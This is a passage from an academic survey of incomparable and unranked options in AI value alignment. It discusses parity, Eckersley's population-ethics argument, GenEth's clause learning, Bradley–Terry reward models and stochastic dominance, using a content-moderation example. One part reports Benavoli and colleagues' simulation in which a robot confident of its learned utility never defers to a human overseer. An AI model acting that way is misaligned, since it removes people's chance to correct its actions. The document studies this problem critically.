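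Chang's main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. Moving back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

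Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". A similar argument would show that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

Chang anticipates the objection and argues that the hard cases are not borderline cases. As Wang explains Chang's view, an arbitrary choice between options on a par is never quite acceptable, which distinguishes them from cases of mere indeterminacy. A coin toss does seem wrong for Sartre's student. But Wang thinks it is fine for someone who cannot rank Lisbon and Barcelona as holiday destinations, and suggests that the student's coin toss is inappropriate because the choice is so important. If Wang is right, Chang's reply doesn't show that parity differs from vagueness.

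The moderation scores contain a similar series. If we make O1 worse in steps of 0.2, its lead over O2 ranges from −1.8 to 0.2 after four steps, so the pair is unranked. After five steps, the lead ranges from −2 to 0, so O2 ranks above O1. Improving O1 by 0.2 at that point makes the pair unranked again. Chang can accept this if the unranked options are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. A program that stores only the ranking cannot distinguish parity from incomparability.

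### Several permissible preferences

On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either one to the other.

Rabinowicz's analysis uses only four familiar attitudes to two options: preferring one, preferring the other, being indifferent, and having no preference. Each value relation corresponds to the set of attitudes that are rationally permissible. At least one attitude must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible sets and as many relations. Rabinowicz presents these relations as logical possibilities, and other requirements may exclude some of them.

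The account also explains the small-improvement judgements. If people may reasonably differ about how much dignity matters, slightly improving the option to censor the post will not make it unreasonable to prefer leaving it up.

Johan Gustafsson objects that Chang's argument applies to preferences as well as to values. If the argument succeeds, there must be a fourth preference relation, in addition to preferring either option and being indifferent. Rabinowicz's account does not allow for one. A defender can answer that the account does not depend on Chang's argument, so anyone persuaded by Elson can reject the argument and keep the account. The defender still has to specify which preferences are rationally permissible. For the moderation agent, that means specifying whether w may be as low as 1 or as high as 2.

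### What an agent should do with an unranked pair

The explanations recommend different responses.

| Explanation | Is one option better? | Natural response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | yes, or they tie, but nobody knows which | look for more information |
| Vagueness | no definite answer | make "better" more precise |
| Incomparability | no | pick either, according to Raz |
| Parity | no, but they are comparable | commit to one |
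| Several permissible preferences | reason permits preferring either | adopt one permissible ranking and act on it |

Looking for information about w makes sense only if w has a correct value. If it does, and every value from 1 to 2 is equally likely, the better option leads by 0.5 points on average, so an agent that found out w would do 0.25 points better on average than one that picked at random. If w has no correct value, there is nothing to find out about it, although the agent may still need other facts, such as who will see the post.

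Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent can justify picking one of two incomparable options. Raz thinks it can, because it has reasons for both. Sen's rule, which allows an agent to choose any option that no other option beats, leads to the same conclusion. Chang thinks a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options, so an agent can justify choosing between options that are on a par but not between incomparable ones.

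Chang says that when options are on a par, people can create new reasons by committing themselves to one. A platform's managers might commit to preserving historical war photographs and then treat that commitment as a reason in later cases. Commitments can also protect an agent from sequences of trades that leave it worse off. It is less clear that a machine could create reasons in this way itself. Wang argues that resolving a hard choice means forming a preference through deliberation, which requires changing one's objectives. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only under learning rules that people have set.

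### Eckersley's argument against complete rankings

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that machines should not use complete rankings to make high-stakes decisions. The argument draws on population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Several theorems in this field show that no complete ranking can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions.

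One of the simplest comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The populations below illustrate it. The numbers represent welfare, where anything above zero is a life worth living and 1, 2 and 3 are very low.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | a million people at 100 |
| Q | the same million at 101, and a vast number of others at 1 |
| R | as many people as Q, all at 2 |
| S | as many people as R, all at 3 |

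The theorem has four conditions:

- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make a population worse. So Q is at least as good as P.
- **Inequality aversion.** If the badly off group is large enough, an equal population with slightly more welfare than that group is at least as good. So R is at least as good as Q.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** Of two equal populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better. So S is better than R.
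- **Quality.** Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare. Let P be such a population, so that P is at least as good as S.

By transitivity, the first three conditions make S better than P, which contradicts the fourth.

Eckersley thinks this matters for existing systems as well as future ones. A system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades off the length and quality of many people's lives, and their fertility. He proposes leaving some pairs of options unranked so that the machine's ranking doesn't contradict a strong moral intuition.

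He proves that leaving one pair unranked is not enough. If the machine leaves only P and S unranked, the other three comparisons still imply, by transitivity, that S ranks above P. At least two of the comparisons in the circle must therefore be unranked.

He also considers a machine that assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one comparison therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a circle of n comparisons, that minimum is 1/n.

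Eckersley responds to several possible objections. A machine could learn its ranking from people, but the same theorem applies if the learned ranking is complete. Another proposal is to set an exchange rate between total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering. He argues that a linear exchange rate between a total and an average makes little sense because, even if it suited the present population, the average might stop making any practical difference once the population grew much larger.

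The most direct reply is to give up one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of very happy people, a much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Accepting it would mean dropping the quality condition in the example. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so widely.

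Disagreement is a reason for caution, but the theorem alone does not favour partial rankings, because no partial ranking fully satisfies all four conditions either. Eckersley's argument therefore also depends on the claim that withholding a judgement is a smaller fault than making one that violates a condition. This claim is plausible when the machine can wait or ask someone, but less so when it must act at once.

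The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the moderation case. Ranking O1 above O2, or O2 above O1, violates none of the four conditions, because neither option changes who exists. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and notes that researchers have already proved some impossibility results about fairness. A designer would still need a result that covers the values in the moderation table.

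Using content moderation as an example, Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any system that keeps several values separate only postpones the trade-off between them. When the system acts, it must apply a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person every time is impractical when there are many decisions.

Eckersley agrees that knowing how to act is the biggest difficulty with partial rankings. But they can still be useful despite Spizzirri's objection, because they can exclude options that rank below others, as when Ashraf rules out the destruction of Iraq. An agent can also pick O2 from an unranked pair without committing itself to the general claim that O2 is better, whereas a fixed weight would apply that claim to every later post.

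### Recognising hard choices

Eckersley notes that when people cannot say which of two actions is better, current systems record either that those people don't know or that the actions are about equally good. He thinks people are sometimes torn between aims they cannot trade off. Wang claims more broadly that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot tell these conflicts from ties. Neither a single score nor dominance distinguishes conflicts from ties, and Wang argues that no later step in the optimisation recovers the difference.

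A system might give two options a 50% chance each because they are equally good, because it lacks information, or because it faces a hard choice. Measuring how undecided the system is doesn't distinguish these cases.

Wang's claim holds for agents that maximise a single function, but not for every agent that looks for undominated options, because a partial ranking can record ties separately from unranked pairs.

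Large language models are a more difficult case. Given a description of the student's situation, one may well produce an answer that calls the choice hard and explains why. Wang doesn't count this as making a hard choice, because the model is predicting text and has no stake in the war or the mother. But the moderation agent only has to identify which pairs to leave unranked, and a model's answers could help with that if they matched people's considered judgements. Wang doubts this would work, because preference data rarely distinguish hard choices from ties.

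Wang's main reason for caring about the problem is that values may have no exact exchange rate. Suppose ethics experts are certain that no single weighting of efficiency and fairness is correct. They would call some choices hard, while an agent with fixed weights would always find a winner or a tie. Wang adds that people may not trust such an agent, just as they would suspect something was wrong with a student who found Sartre's choice easy.

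Chang and the philosopher Bryce Goodman had already argued that AI design makes no room for hard choices. Chang concludes that a machine facing one should stop and wait for human input. Wang agrees that there is a problem but makes several criticisms:

- Chang does not specify which kind of AI she means, and Goodman considers only supervised and reinforcement learning.
- Neither explains why machines must recognise hard choices, although people have long accepted decisions from ordinary software that cannot.
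- Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons for action, and current machines do not respond to reasons.
- Neither makes a constructive proposal.

The second criticism is useful because it concerns what goes wrong in practice. The third is weaker, since designers could record which options are on a par even if the machine did not understand why. The last seems unfair to Chang, because stopping for human input is a proposal. Wang's better objection to it is that a self-driving car would create new dangers by handing over every hard choice.

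Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that must all agree before the agent forms a preference. We can try it on the moderation case with two models at a time.

| Weights on f3 in the two models | O1's lead over O2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.4 | −1 and −0.2 | prefers O2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 and 1 | hard choice |
| 1.6 and 2 | 0.2 and 1 | prefers O1 |

The ensemble classifies the choice as hard only if its designers include weights both above and below 1.5. It does pass the small-improvement test, since adding 0.2 to O1 in the middle row changes O1's leads to −0.8 and 1.2, and the models still rank the options in opposite orders.

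The ensemble can mistake ties for hard choices, though. If the models differ only in their weight on f3, they can both score two options equally only when those options do equally well on f3. If someone considered O1 and O2 exactly tied, at w = 1.5, an ensemble with models at 1.4 and 1.6 would still classify the pair as a hard choice.

Models may also disagree because of errors in their training, and the ensemble would classify that as a hard choice too. Wang insists that incommensurability is different from uncertainty, but disagreement between models does not by itself show which of the two is present.

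To test the ensemble, researchers could offer people gradually better versions of censoring and record when they begin to prefer it to leaving the post up. With weights of 1 and 2, the ensemble predicts that this will take about 1 point of improvement.

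## Learning evaluations from human judgements

A designer can ask people to judge particular cases and have a program find an evaluation that fits their answers, instead of setting weights or priorities by hand. People may say which of two options is better, or which options are permissible. The program applies the evaluation to cases that nobody has judged, and the kind of ranking it produces depends on how it represents the evaluation.

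### GenEth: clauses from ethicists' cases

Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth* (2014; journal version 2018), describe an early program that builds ethical principles in a dialogue with ethicists. The program learns from cases on which ethicists agree, because the Andersons think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

GenEth describes each action by a list of whole numbers, one per duty. Positive numbers show how far the action satisfies a duty, and negative numbers show how far it violates one. In one example, a car can take control from its driver, who is moving into a clear lane with an object ahead. Taking control gets (1, −1, −1) on the duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver in charge gets (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in charge.

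For this case, GenEth subtracts the other action's numbers from the preferred action's and stores the result, (0, 0, 2). It also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a negative case that the principle must reject.

A principle consists of one or more clauses, each with a lower bound for every duty. One action is ethically preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the bounds of at least one clause:

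p(a₁, a₂) is true when, for some clause j, Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty i

Here Δdᵢ is the difference between the actions on duty i, and vᵢⱼ is the bound that clause j sets for that duty. Dennis and Fisher describe this as dividing a space with one dimension per duty into regions, each with a preferred action.

To find the bounds, GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that derives logical rules from positive and negative examples. It starts with a single clause whose bounds are so low that it accepts every case. It then raises them until the clause rejects all the negative cases. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another clause to cover it. The first driving case produces one condition, that the difference in autonomy is at least −1. In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane and the ethicist wants the car to take control, which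 gives (0, 2, −2). The principle now accepts an action if either of these clauses holds:

- The differences in staying in lane and in autonomy are both at least −1.
- The difference in staying in lane is at least 1.

GenEth keeps its clauses as general as the cases allow so that they apply to new situations, but this can make them too general. The six driving cases in the paper yield five clauses. Under one, an action is preferable if it is better by 1 at preventing collisions, and another clause does the same for preventing imminent harm to people. So if one action saves the car and another saves a pedestrian, each counts as preferable to the other. None of the six cases involves a conflict between these two duties. Anderson and Anderson expect that more cases would refine the principle.

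### How the clauses explain a choice

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) shows how a robot that cares for an elderly person can explain its choices using such a principle. The robot has six possible actions, and its principle has seven duties and ten clauses. In the main example, the patient has refused medication after a reminder. The robot's top-ranked action is to warn that it will notify an overseer. One clause explains why this ranks above charging its battery.

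| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Lowest difference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Minimise harm to patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximise good to patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

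The clause requires an improvement only on the duty concerning harm, so the robot can explain that reducing harm to the patient outweighs the lower readiness and the loss of autonomy. According to Anderson and Anderson, a system can also trace a clause back to the cases that produced it and cite those cases in support.

The clauses can also show that neither of two actions is justified over the other. Suppose one action is better by 1 for the patient's good, the other is better by 3 for readiness, and they are equal on everything else. One clause accepts the first action over the second, and another accepts the second over the first. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is "no ethical justification to choose one over the other". Formally this is a tie, because each action counts as at least as good as the other, but it looks more like a conflict, because the two clauses favour opposite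 actions.

Other pairs satisfy no clause in either direction, such as when one action is better by 2 for the patient's good and the other is better by 1 for autonomy. That pair is unranked, and the best response may be to ask the ethicists for another case.

### Clauses that form a circle

A principle of this kind does not always produce a ranking. Suppose there are two duties and three actions, a = (2, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 2). The ethicists judge two pairs, preferring a to b and c to a. The differences are a − b = (1, −1) and c − a = (−2, 2). A principle with one clause requiring a difference of at least (1, −1) and another requiring at least (−2, 2) accepts both cases and rejects their reverses, so it meets GenEth's conditions for learning. But b − c is also (1, −1), so b beats c. The three actions therefore form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

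The ethicists' two answers are consistent, since they fit a ranking with c first, a second and b third. The circle appears because GenEth compares actions only by their differences, so it has to give the same verdict on a and b as on b and c. In effect, it assumes that all the steps between degrees of a duty are equal. Changing the clauses would not remove the circle, since any principle that accepts these two differences and rejects their reverses produces it.

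If the ethicists also judged b against c and preferred c, GenEth would detect that two pairs with identical differences had opposite verdicts. It would then search for a missing feature or a wider range of degrees. The first two judgements alone don't contradict each other.

Anderson and Anderson write that a principle "can be used to define a transitive binary relation" over actions. But their learning conditions apply to one pair at a time, which does not guarantee transitivity. Liao and colleagues deal with clauses that favour opposite actions in a single pair, but their definitions do not rule out preference cycles among three or more actions either.

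The eldercare principle itself allows one. Suppose the robot can recharge, stand by or assist the patient, and the actions differ only on these two duties.

| Action | Readiness | Good to patient |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 2 | −1 |
| Stand by | 0 | 0 |
| Assist | −2 | 1 |

Under one clause, a gain of 1 in the patient's good outweighs a fall of up to 3 in readiness, so standing by beats recharging and assisting beats standing by. Under another, a gain of 3 in readiness outweighs a fall of up to 2 in the patient's good, so recharging beats assisting. No clause supports the reverse of any of these judgements. Liao and colleagues work through two situations, neither of which contains these three actions, so the robot may never encounter this cycle.

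The robot sorts its actions with the principle and performs the first one. If the principle ranked assist above stand by, stand by above recharge, and recharge above assist, the robot's choice could depend on the order in which the program listed the actions. A sorting routine that compares neighbours would leave both "assist, stand by, recharge" and "recharge, assist, stand by" unchanged, because each action in either list beats the next.

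Liao and colleagues' explanation method would reveal the problem. It treats the case for each action as an argument that other arguments can attack, and it accepts an argument only as part of a consistent set that counters every attack. Here, the argument for recharging attacks the argument for assisting. Only the argument for standing by can counter that attack, but it conflicts with the argument for assisting, because assisting beats standing by. The same is true of each action in turn, so the method justifies none of them. Liao and colleagues prove that their explanations match the sorted list, but the proof assumes that the first action in the list is at least as good as every other, which is false when the preferences form a circle.

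### Testing GenEth against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. Most of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question. The most contested questions were about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

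One of the five ethicists had worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four matched it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which the principles fit by design. Agreement on these questions shows that other ethicists share the project's judgements. Only the remaining eleven or so questions test whether the clauses extend correctly to new cases. Each question also posed a single dilemma, so the test could not reveal whether the system ranked three actions in a circle.

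### Learning the weights of reasons

A program that learns weights cannot rank options in a cycle if it ranks them by their total scores. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit learn such weights from cases labelled with their permissible options.

They treat a moral consideration as a reason for or against an option, with a certain weight. Other facts can increase, reduce or cancel that weight. In their example, you can eat a piece of cake or give it to your hungry niece. You promised your mother you would eat it (weight 2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) are reasons to give it to her, but she stole a toy earlier, which is a reason not to (3). Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2.

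Your mother then releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason. Your niece sincerely regrets the theft, which reduces its weight by 2. The score is now 2 for eating the cake and 4 for giving it away. Only the highest-scoring options are permissible, so you must give it to her.

This approach can represent the interaction between public-domain status (f5) and historical value, which no single weight on f5 could. A designer could specify that public-domain status stops counting in favour of publication when a photograph of a naked child has no historical value.

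The designer or an expert has to supply the reasons and the connections between them. A genetic algorithm then estimates the weights. It starts with ten sets of weights and scores each set by how many training cases it labels correctly. It keeps the better sets, combines parts of others and changes some weights at random. After 100 rounds, it returns the best set it has.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data. They generated random networks of considerations, calculated which of five options were permissible in each of 500 cases, and then hid the weights. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and predicted the labels of the other 300. With 50 considerations, it was right about 90% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when each training label had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one.

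The researchers suspected that much of the accuracy came from the structure of the cases. They gave every consideration the same weight, without any learning, and still predicted 62% to 73% of the labels, depending on how they combined the weights. They estimate that good weights account for 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but their figures imply 22 to 28. Random errors are easier to cope with than shared ones, since ethicists with the same bias would all push the weights in the same direction. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the method is not yet ready for real-world use.

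Permissibility labels also reveal only part of a ranking. Suppose only the best of Gustafsson's three acts is permissible. Swapping the values of the other two, 99 and 0, would not change the labels. An algorithm could therefore label every case correctly and still rank the forbidden options in the wrong order. Adding cases in which the best option is unavailable would help, as in van Benthem's method.

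Unranked pairs cause a further problem, because in this model two options are both permissible only if they tie for the highest score. Suppose an ethicist labels both censoring the "Napalm Girl" post (O1) and leaving it up (O2) permissible because neither seems better. Under the original coding, the model can reproduce this label only if the weight w on f3 (the photo of a naked child) is exactly 1.5. Any small improvement to censoring would then make leaving the post up forbidden, even though the ethicist never said that.

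Even without such labels, several weights may fit the data. For example, the two earlier moderation decisions fit any w between 1 and 1.5, and the genetic algorithm would return only one of these values.

### From pairwise choices to one score

Developers commonly use pairwise choices to align large language models with human values. As Benavoli and colleagues describe the process, the model produces two answers and a person chooses the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict such choices and then use it to adjust the language model.

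Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option x has a score r(x), and the probability that a person chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70 out of 100 people prefer leaving the post up to censoring it, and there is no other data, the best-fitting scores put O2 ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. An even split would give the two options equal scores.

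Scoring options this way imposes a complete ranking, because any two scores are either equal or ordered. It also constrains the predicted strength of people's preferences. If 70% prefer x to y and 70% prefer y to z, the formula predicts that about 84% will prefer x to z. Suppose instead that 70% prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle. With equal numbers of choices for each pair, the best-fitting scores are all the same, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, although people split 70 to 30 each time.

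The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one option over the other, which can differ from how much better that option is. Almost everyone might prefer a polite answer to a slightly less polite one, which would produce a large gap over a trivial matter, while a serious moral question that divides people evenly would produce no gap. A designer who reads these scores as amounts of moral value would therefore conclude that the trivial choice matters more.

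Adding the same number to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scores also have no natural zero.

### When people have to choose

Pairwise training usually requires people to choose between two answers even when they find them incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues show how these forced choices can lead a machine to model a rational person as irrational.

They assume that the person has two utility functions, such as one for dignity and one for historical memory. When forced to choose between options that each do better on one of them, the person combines the two into a weighted average. The person intends to give the first utility a weight of t, but the weight varies from one choice to the next. Benavoli and colleagues draw it each time from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1, with mean t and a strength s that controls how little it varies. For large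 s, the probability of choosing x over y is approximately

P(x over y) ≈ Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's value minus y's on the first and second utilities, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In the earlier example, censoring the post scored 10 for dignity and 0 for historical memory, and leaving it up scored 0 and 10. Suppose the person gives dignity an average weight of 0.55 and s is 100. The formula then gives a probability of about 84% that the person will censor the post, so the same person would leave it up about one time in six. If one option were better on both dignity and historical memory, the person would choose it every time.

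A machine that assumes a single utility function would treat these reversals as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this can make it less likely to consult people. In their model, a robot can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to a human, who may approve or stop the proposed action. A robot that is certain what the human values gains nothing by deferring to someone it expects to choose wrongly sometimes. In each of 1,000 simulations with ordinary noisy choices, the robot learned from 30 comparisons. When it kept only its best estimate of the human's utility, it never deferred.

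Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start". That seems too strong. The result that the robot never defers assumes that it ignores its own uncertainty, and in the same simulations, robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes deferred. The formula also depends on the weight changing between choices. Someone who settled on 0.55 and kept to it would answer consistently, and the machine would learn a complete ranking without any sign that the person had found the options incomparable. They note, however, that other ways of making forced choices can have the same effect as theirs.

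Pooling choices from several people adds another ambiguity. If each person had a stable weight but the weights differed between people, the pooled choices could look just like those of one person whose weight varied. A reward model trained on them therefore cannot be used to determine whether individuals are undecided or the group is divided.

### Letting people decline to choose

One remedy is to let people select both options. Benavoli and colleagues give two reasons why people might do this. The options' utilities may be too close to tell apart, or each option may be better on a different utility. A single score with a margin can represent the first case, but the second requires at least two scores.

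In a simulated example, a person with two hidden utility functions made 100 choices among 60 options. Given one option with utilities of 9.1 and 8.88 and another with 9.47 and 3.05, the person kept both, because each was better on one utility. Given the second option and a third with 7.25 and 1.79, the person kept only the second, because it was better on both. From such answers, the program recovered both utility functions well enough to reproduce the choices.

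The program recovered only the order of the options on each utility, so the result supports a ranking by dominance but not a weighted sum. The program also needed the number of utilities, two, as an input. With real people, a designer would have to decide how many to look for, and the utilities the program found might not correspond to recognisable values such as dignity and historical memory.

A "tie" answer does not show whether people found two options equally good or incomparable. Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry formula to give ties their own probability, which is highest when the scores are equal. If most people answered "tie" for O1 and O2 because they found them incomparable, the model would give them nearly equal scores. A moderate improvement to O1 would then make it the predicted favourite, even if those people still could not choose.

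The wording of the extra answer matters for the same reason. Buyl and colleagues let GPT-4o answer that neither of two responses followed a principle better, which could mean that both followed it equally well or that the principle was irrelevant. People who compare options as a whole could have separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare". A designer could check whether people really distinguish the two answers by slightly improving one option and asking again.

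Designers can also ask people to grade options on a written rubric with separate criteria, such as dignity, accuracy and public interest. If the program adds the grades into one reward, it produces another weighted sum and so a complete ranking. Keeping the grades separate lets the designer rank options by dominance instead, and graders don't have to decide how much loss of dignity a historical photograph justifies.

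## Ranking options under uncertainty

A machine has to choose an option before it knows the outcome, whereas people who grade options on a rubric often have a particular outcome in mind. If the moderation agent leaves the "Napalm Girl" post up, the photograph may teach readers about the war, or other users may copy it and mock the child. Baum and Slavkovik call this descriptive uncertainty, which comes from incomplete information about the world, such as the context or the likely results of an action. Moral uncertainty arises when there is no agreement or clear guidance on which principles, reasons or values should govern the decision. Data about the post's readers would reduce the agent's descriptive uncertainty, but not its moral uncertainty about how much dignity matters compared with historical memory.

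### Expected value and the steps between grades

The usual way to evaluate an action with several possible outcomes is to calculate its expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose blurring the photograph is certain to turn out "fair", while leaving it up has an even chance of turning out "excellent" or "poor".

| Numbers for poor, fair, good, excellent | Certain "fair" | Even chance of "excellent" or "poor" | Ranks higher |
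|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | the gamble |
| 1, 3, 3.5, 4 | 3 | 2.5 | certainty |

Both codings put the grades in the right order, but they rank the options differently. This is because the certain option has the higher expected value only if the step from poor to fair is larger than the step from fair to excellent. Comparing options by expected value therefore requires an interval scale.

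Judgements about gambles can supply this information. Suppose ethicists consider a guaranteed "fair" outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of "excellent" and a 30% chance of "poor". Then "fair" lies 70% of the way from "poor" to "excellent", and blurring ranks above the even chance. But the ethicists may not find any percentage that makes the gamble exactly as good as "fair". Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that a utility function requires a complete ranking, so standard decision theory gives no guidance to someone who leaves some outcomes unranked.

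Some rules use only the order of the outcomes. Maximin picks the action with the best worst outcome, here blurring, and maximax picks the action with the best possible outcome, here leaving the post up. Bales and colleagues consider both rules absurdly extreme. Maximin would still choose blurring if leaving the post up had only a one-in-a-million chance of a poor result.

### Stochastic dominance

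A more cautious rule, first-order stochastic dominance, uses the probabilities as well as the order. One action dominates another if, for every grade, it is at least as likely to reach that grade or a better one, and for at least one grade it is more likely to.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives an example of two gambles on a coin toss. The first pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the second pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but it stochastically dominates the second because its overall prospects are better, with even chances of $4 and $2 instead of $3 and $1.

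This rule suits grades because it gives the same answer as expected value under every coding that keeps them in order. If c is the number given to each grade, the expected value is

c(poor) + [c(fair) − c(poor)] × P(fair or better) + [c(good) − c(fair)] × P(good or better) + [c(excellent) − c(good)] × P(excellent)

If one action is at least as likely as another to pass every step, and more likely to pass at least one, it has the higher expected value whatever the sizes of the steps. If each action is more likely than the other to pass some step, a designer can give either one the higher expected value by making the step it is more likely to pass large enough.

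Blurring the post is more likely to have at least a fair result (100% against 50%), but leaving it up is more likely to have at least a good one (50% against 0%), so the two options are unranked. If adding a warning raised the chance of an excellent result from 50% to 60%, leaving the post up with a warning would dominate leaving it up without one, but it would still be unranked against blurring. Even an option with a 99% chance of an excellent result would be unranked against blurring if it had a 1% chance of a poor one.

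A designer can rank more pairs of options without putting exact numbers on the grades. Suppose people agree only that the step from "fair" to "excellent" is at least as large as the step from "poor" to "fair". Then an option with a more than 50% chance of being "excellent", and otherwise "poor", ranks above one that is certain to be "fair".

### Hare's two boxes

Stochastic dominance becomes controversial when some of the outcomes are unranked. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has no preference between two items, A and B, and still has none if either comes with a small bonus. In his game, a coin toss decides which item goes in the left box and which in the right. The player then sees a dollar go into the right box and must choose a box without looking inside. We can write A+ and B+ for the items with the dollar.

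| Choice | If A is in the right box | If B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | A+ | B+ |
| Left box | B | A |

Comparing the boxes state by state gives no ranking, because A+ is unranked against B, and B+ is unranked against A. Comparing their overall prospects favours the right box, because it offers even chances of A+ and B+, while the left box offers even chances of A and B.

A machine could face the same problem. Suppose a platform has two filters, R and L, and a hidden coin toss decides which one censors the post and which leaves it up. Filter R also sends the poster an explanation, worth 0.2 points either way. If the weight w on f3 (the photo of a naked child) can again be anything from 1 to 2, the weightings still disagree about which filter is better, whichever way the coin lands. But R's expected score is 0.2 higher under every weighting. An agent that averages over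 the coin toss before checking whether the weightings agree therefore ranks R first, while an agent that checks each outcome of the toss separately does not.

### Arguments about the bonus

Bales and colleagues think the player may take the left box. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits any action whose outcome in every state is no worse than the outcomes of the alternatives. Hare argues for the same conclusion on different grounds. A player who could see inside the boxes would have no preference between them, and it seems permissible to defer to a better-informed version of oneself.

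Hare also argues for taking the right box. The dollar is a reason to take it, and the player knows of no reason to take the left box. He compares the game to one with a single box, which contains A or B depending on a coin toss. The player can take that box with or without a dollar, and should obviously take the dollar. The prospects are the same as in the two-box game, so if prospects determine what is permissible, the player must take the right box in that game.

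In reply to the argument from reasons, Bales and colleagues describe a charity that tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right box. If the casual voucher goes in the left box, the charity also adds a suit to both boxes. Each box offers the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, so the right box seems better because of the extra dollar. But only the left box can contain both a suit and the casual voucher, which is by far the outcome the person wants most. This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item. It does not apply to stochastic dominance, which compares complete outcomes and does not rank the right box higher in this example.

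Bales and colleagues also object to prospectism, the theory Hare leans towards. It permits an action only if it has the highest expected utility under some way of completing the person's ranking. If a die decides the contents and the right box has only a one-in-six chance of containing A, some completions favour the left box, so prospectism permits either choice. In the one-box game, however, the dollar is worth taking whatever the odds.

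This objection is weaker for an agent with a limited range of weights. Filter R still ranks above L if its chance of censoring the post is between 40% and 60%, because an imbalance that small cannot outweigh the explanation. Outside that range, the filters differ substantially in their chance of censoring the post, so it seems right that a small bonus like the explanation no longer determines the ranking.

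Francis and Gustafsson think the argument from deference proves too much. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that a better-informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet not betting may be the only rational choice.

They also show that a stronger state-by-state rule can produce a circle. It ranks one gamble above another if its outcome is better in at least one state and worse in none. Consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

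| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ beats G₂ because it is better in state 1 and unranked against it in the other states. Similarly, G₂ beats G₃ and G₃ beats G₁. Competitiveness avoids this cycle because it only determines which actions are permissible and never ranks one above another.

Francis and Gustafsson argue against the state-by-state approach mainly by comparing the left box with a right box that has no dollar. These boxes differ only in which side of the coin gives A and which gives B. If that doesn't matter, they are equally good. Adding the dollar improves the right box in both states, so by transitivity the right box with the dollar is better than the left box.

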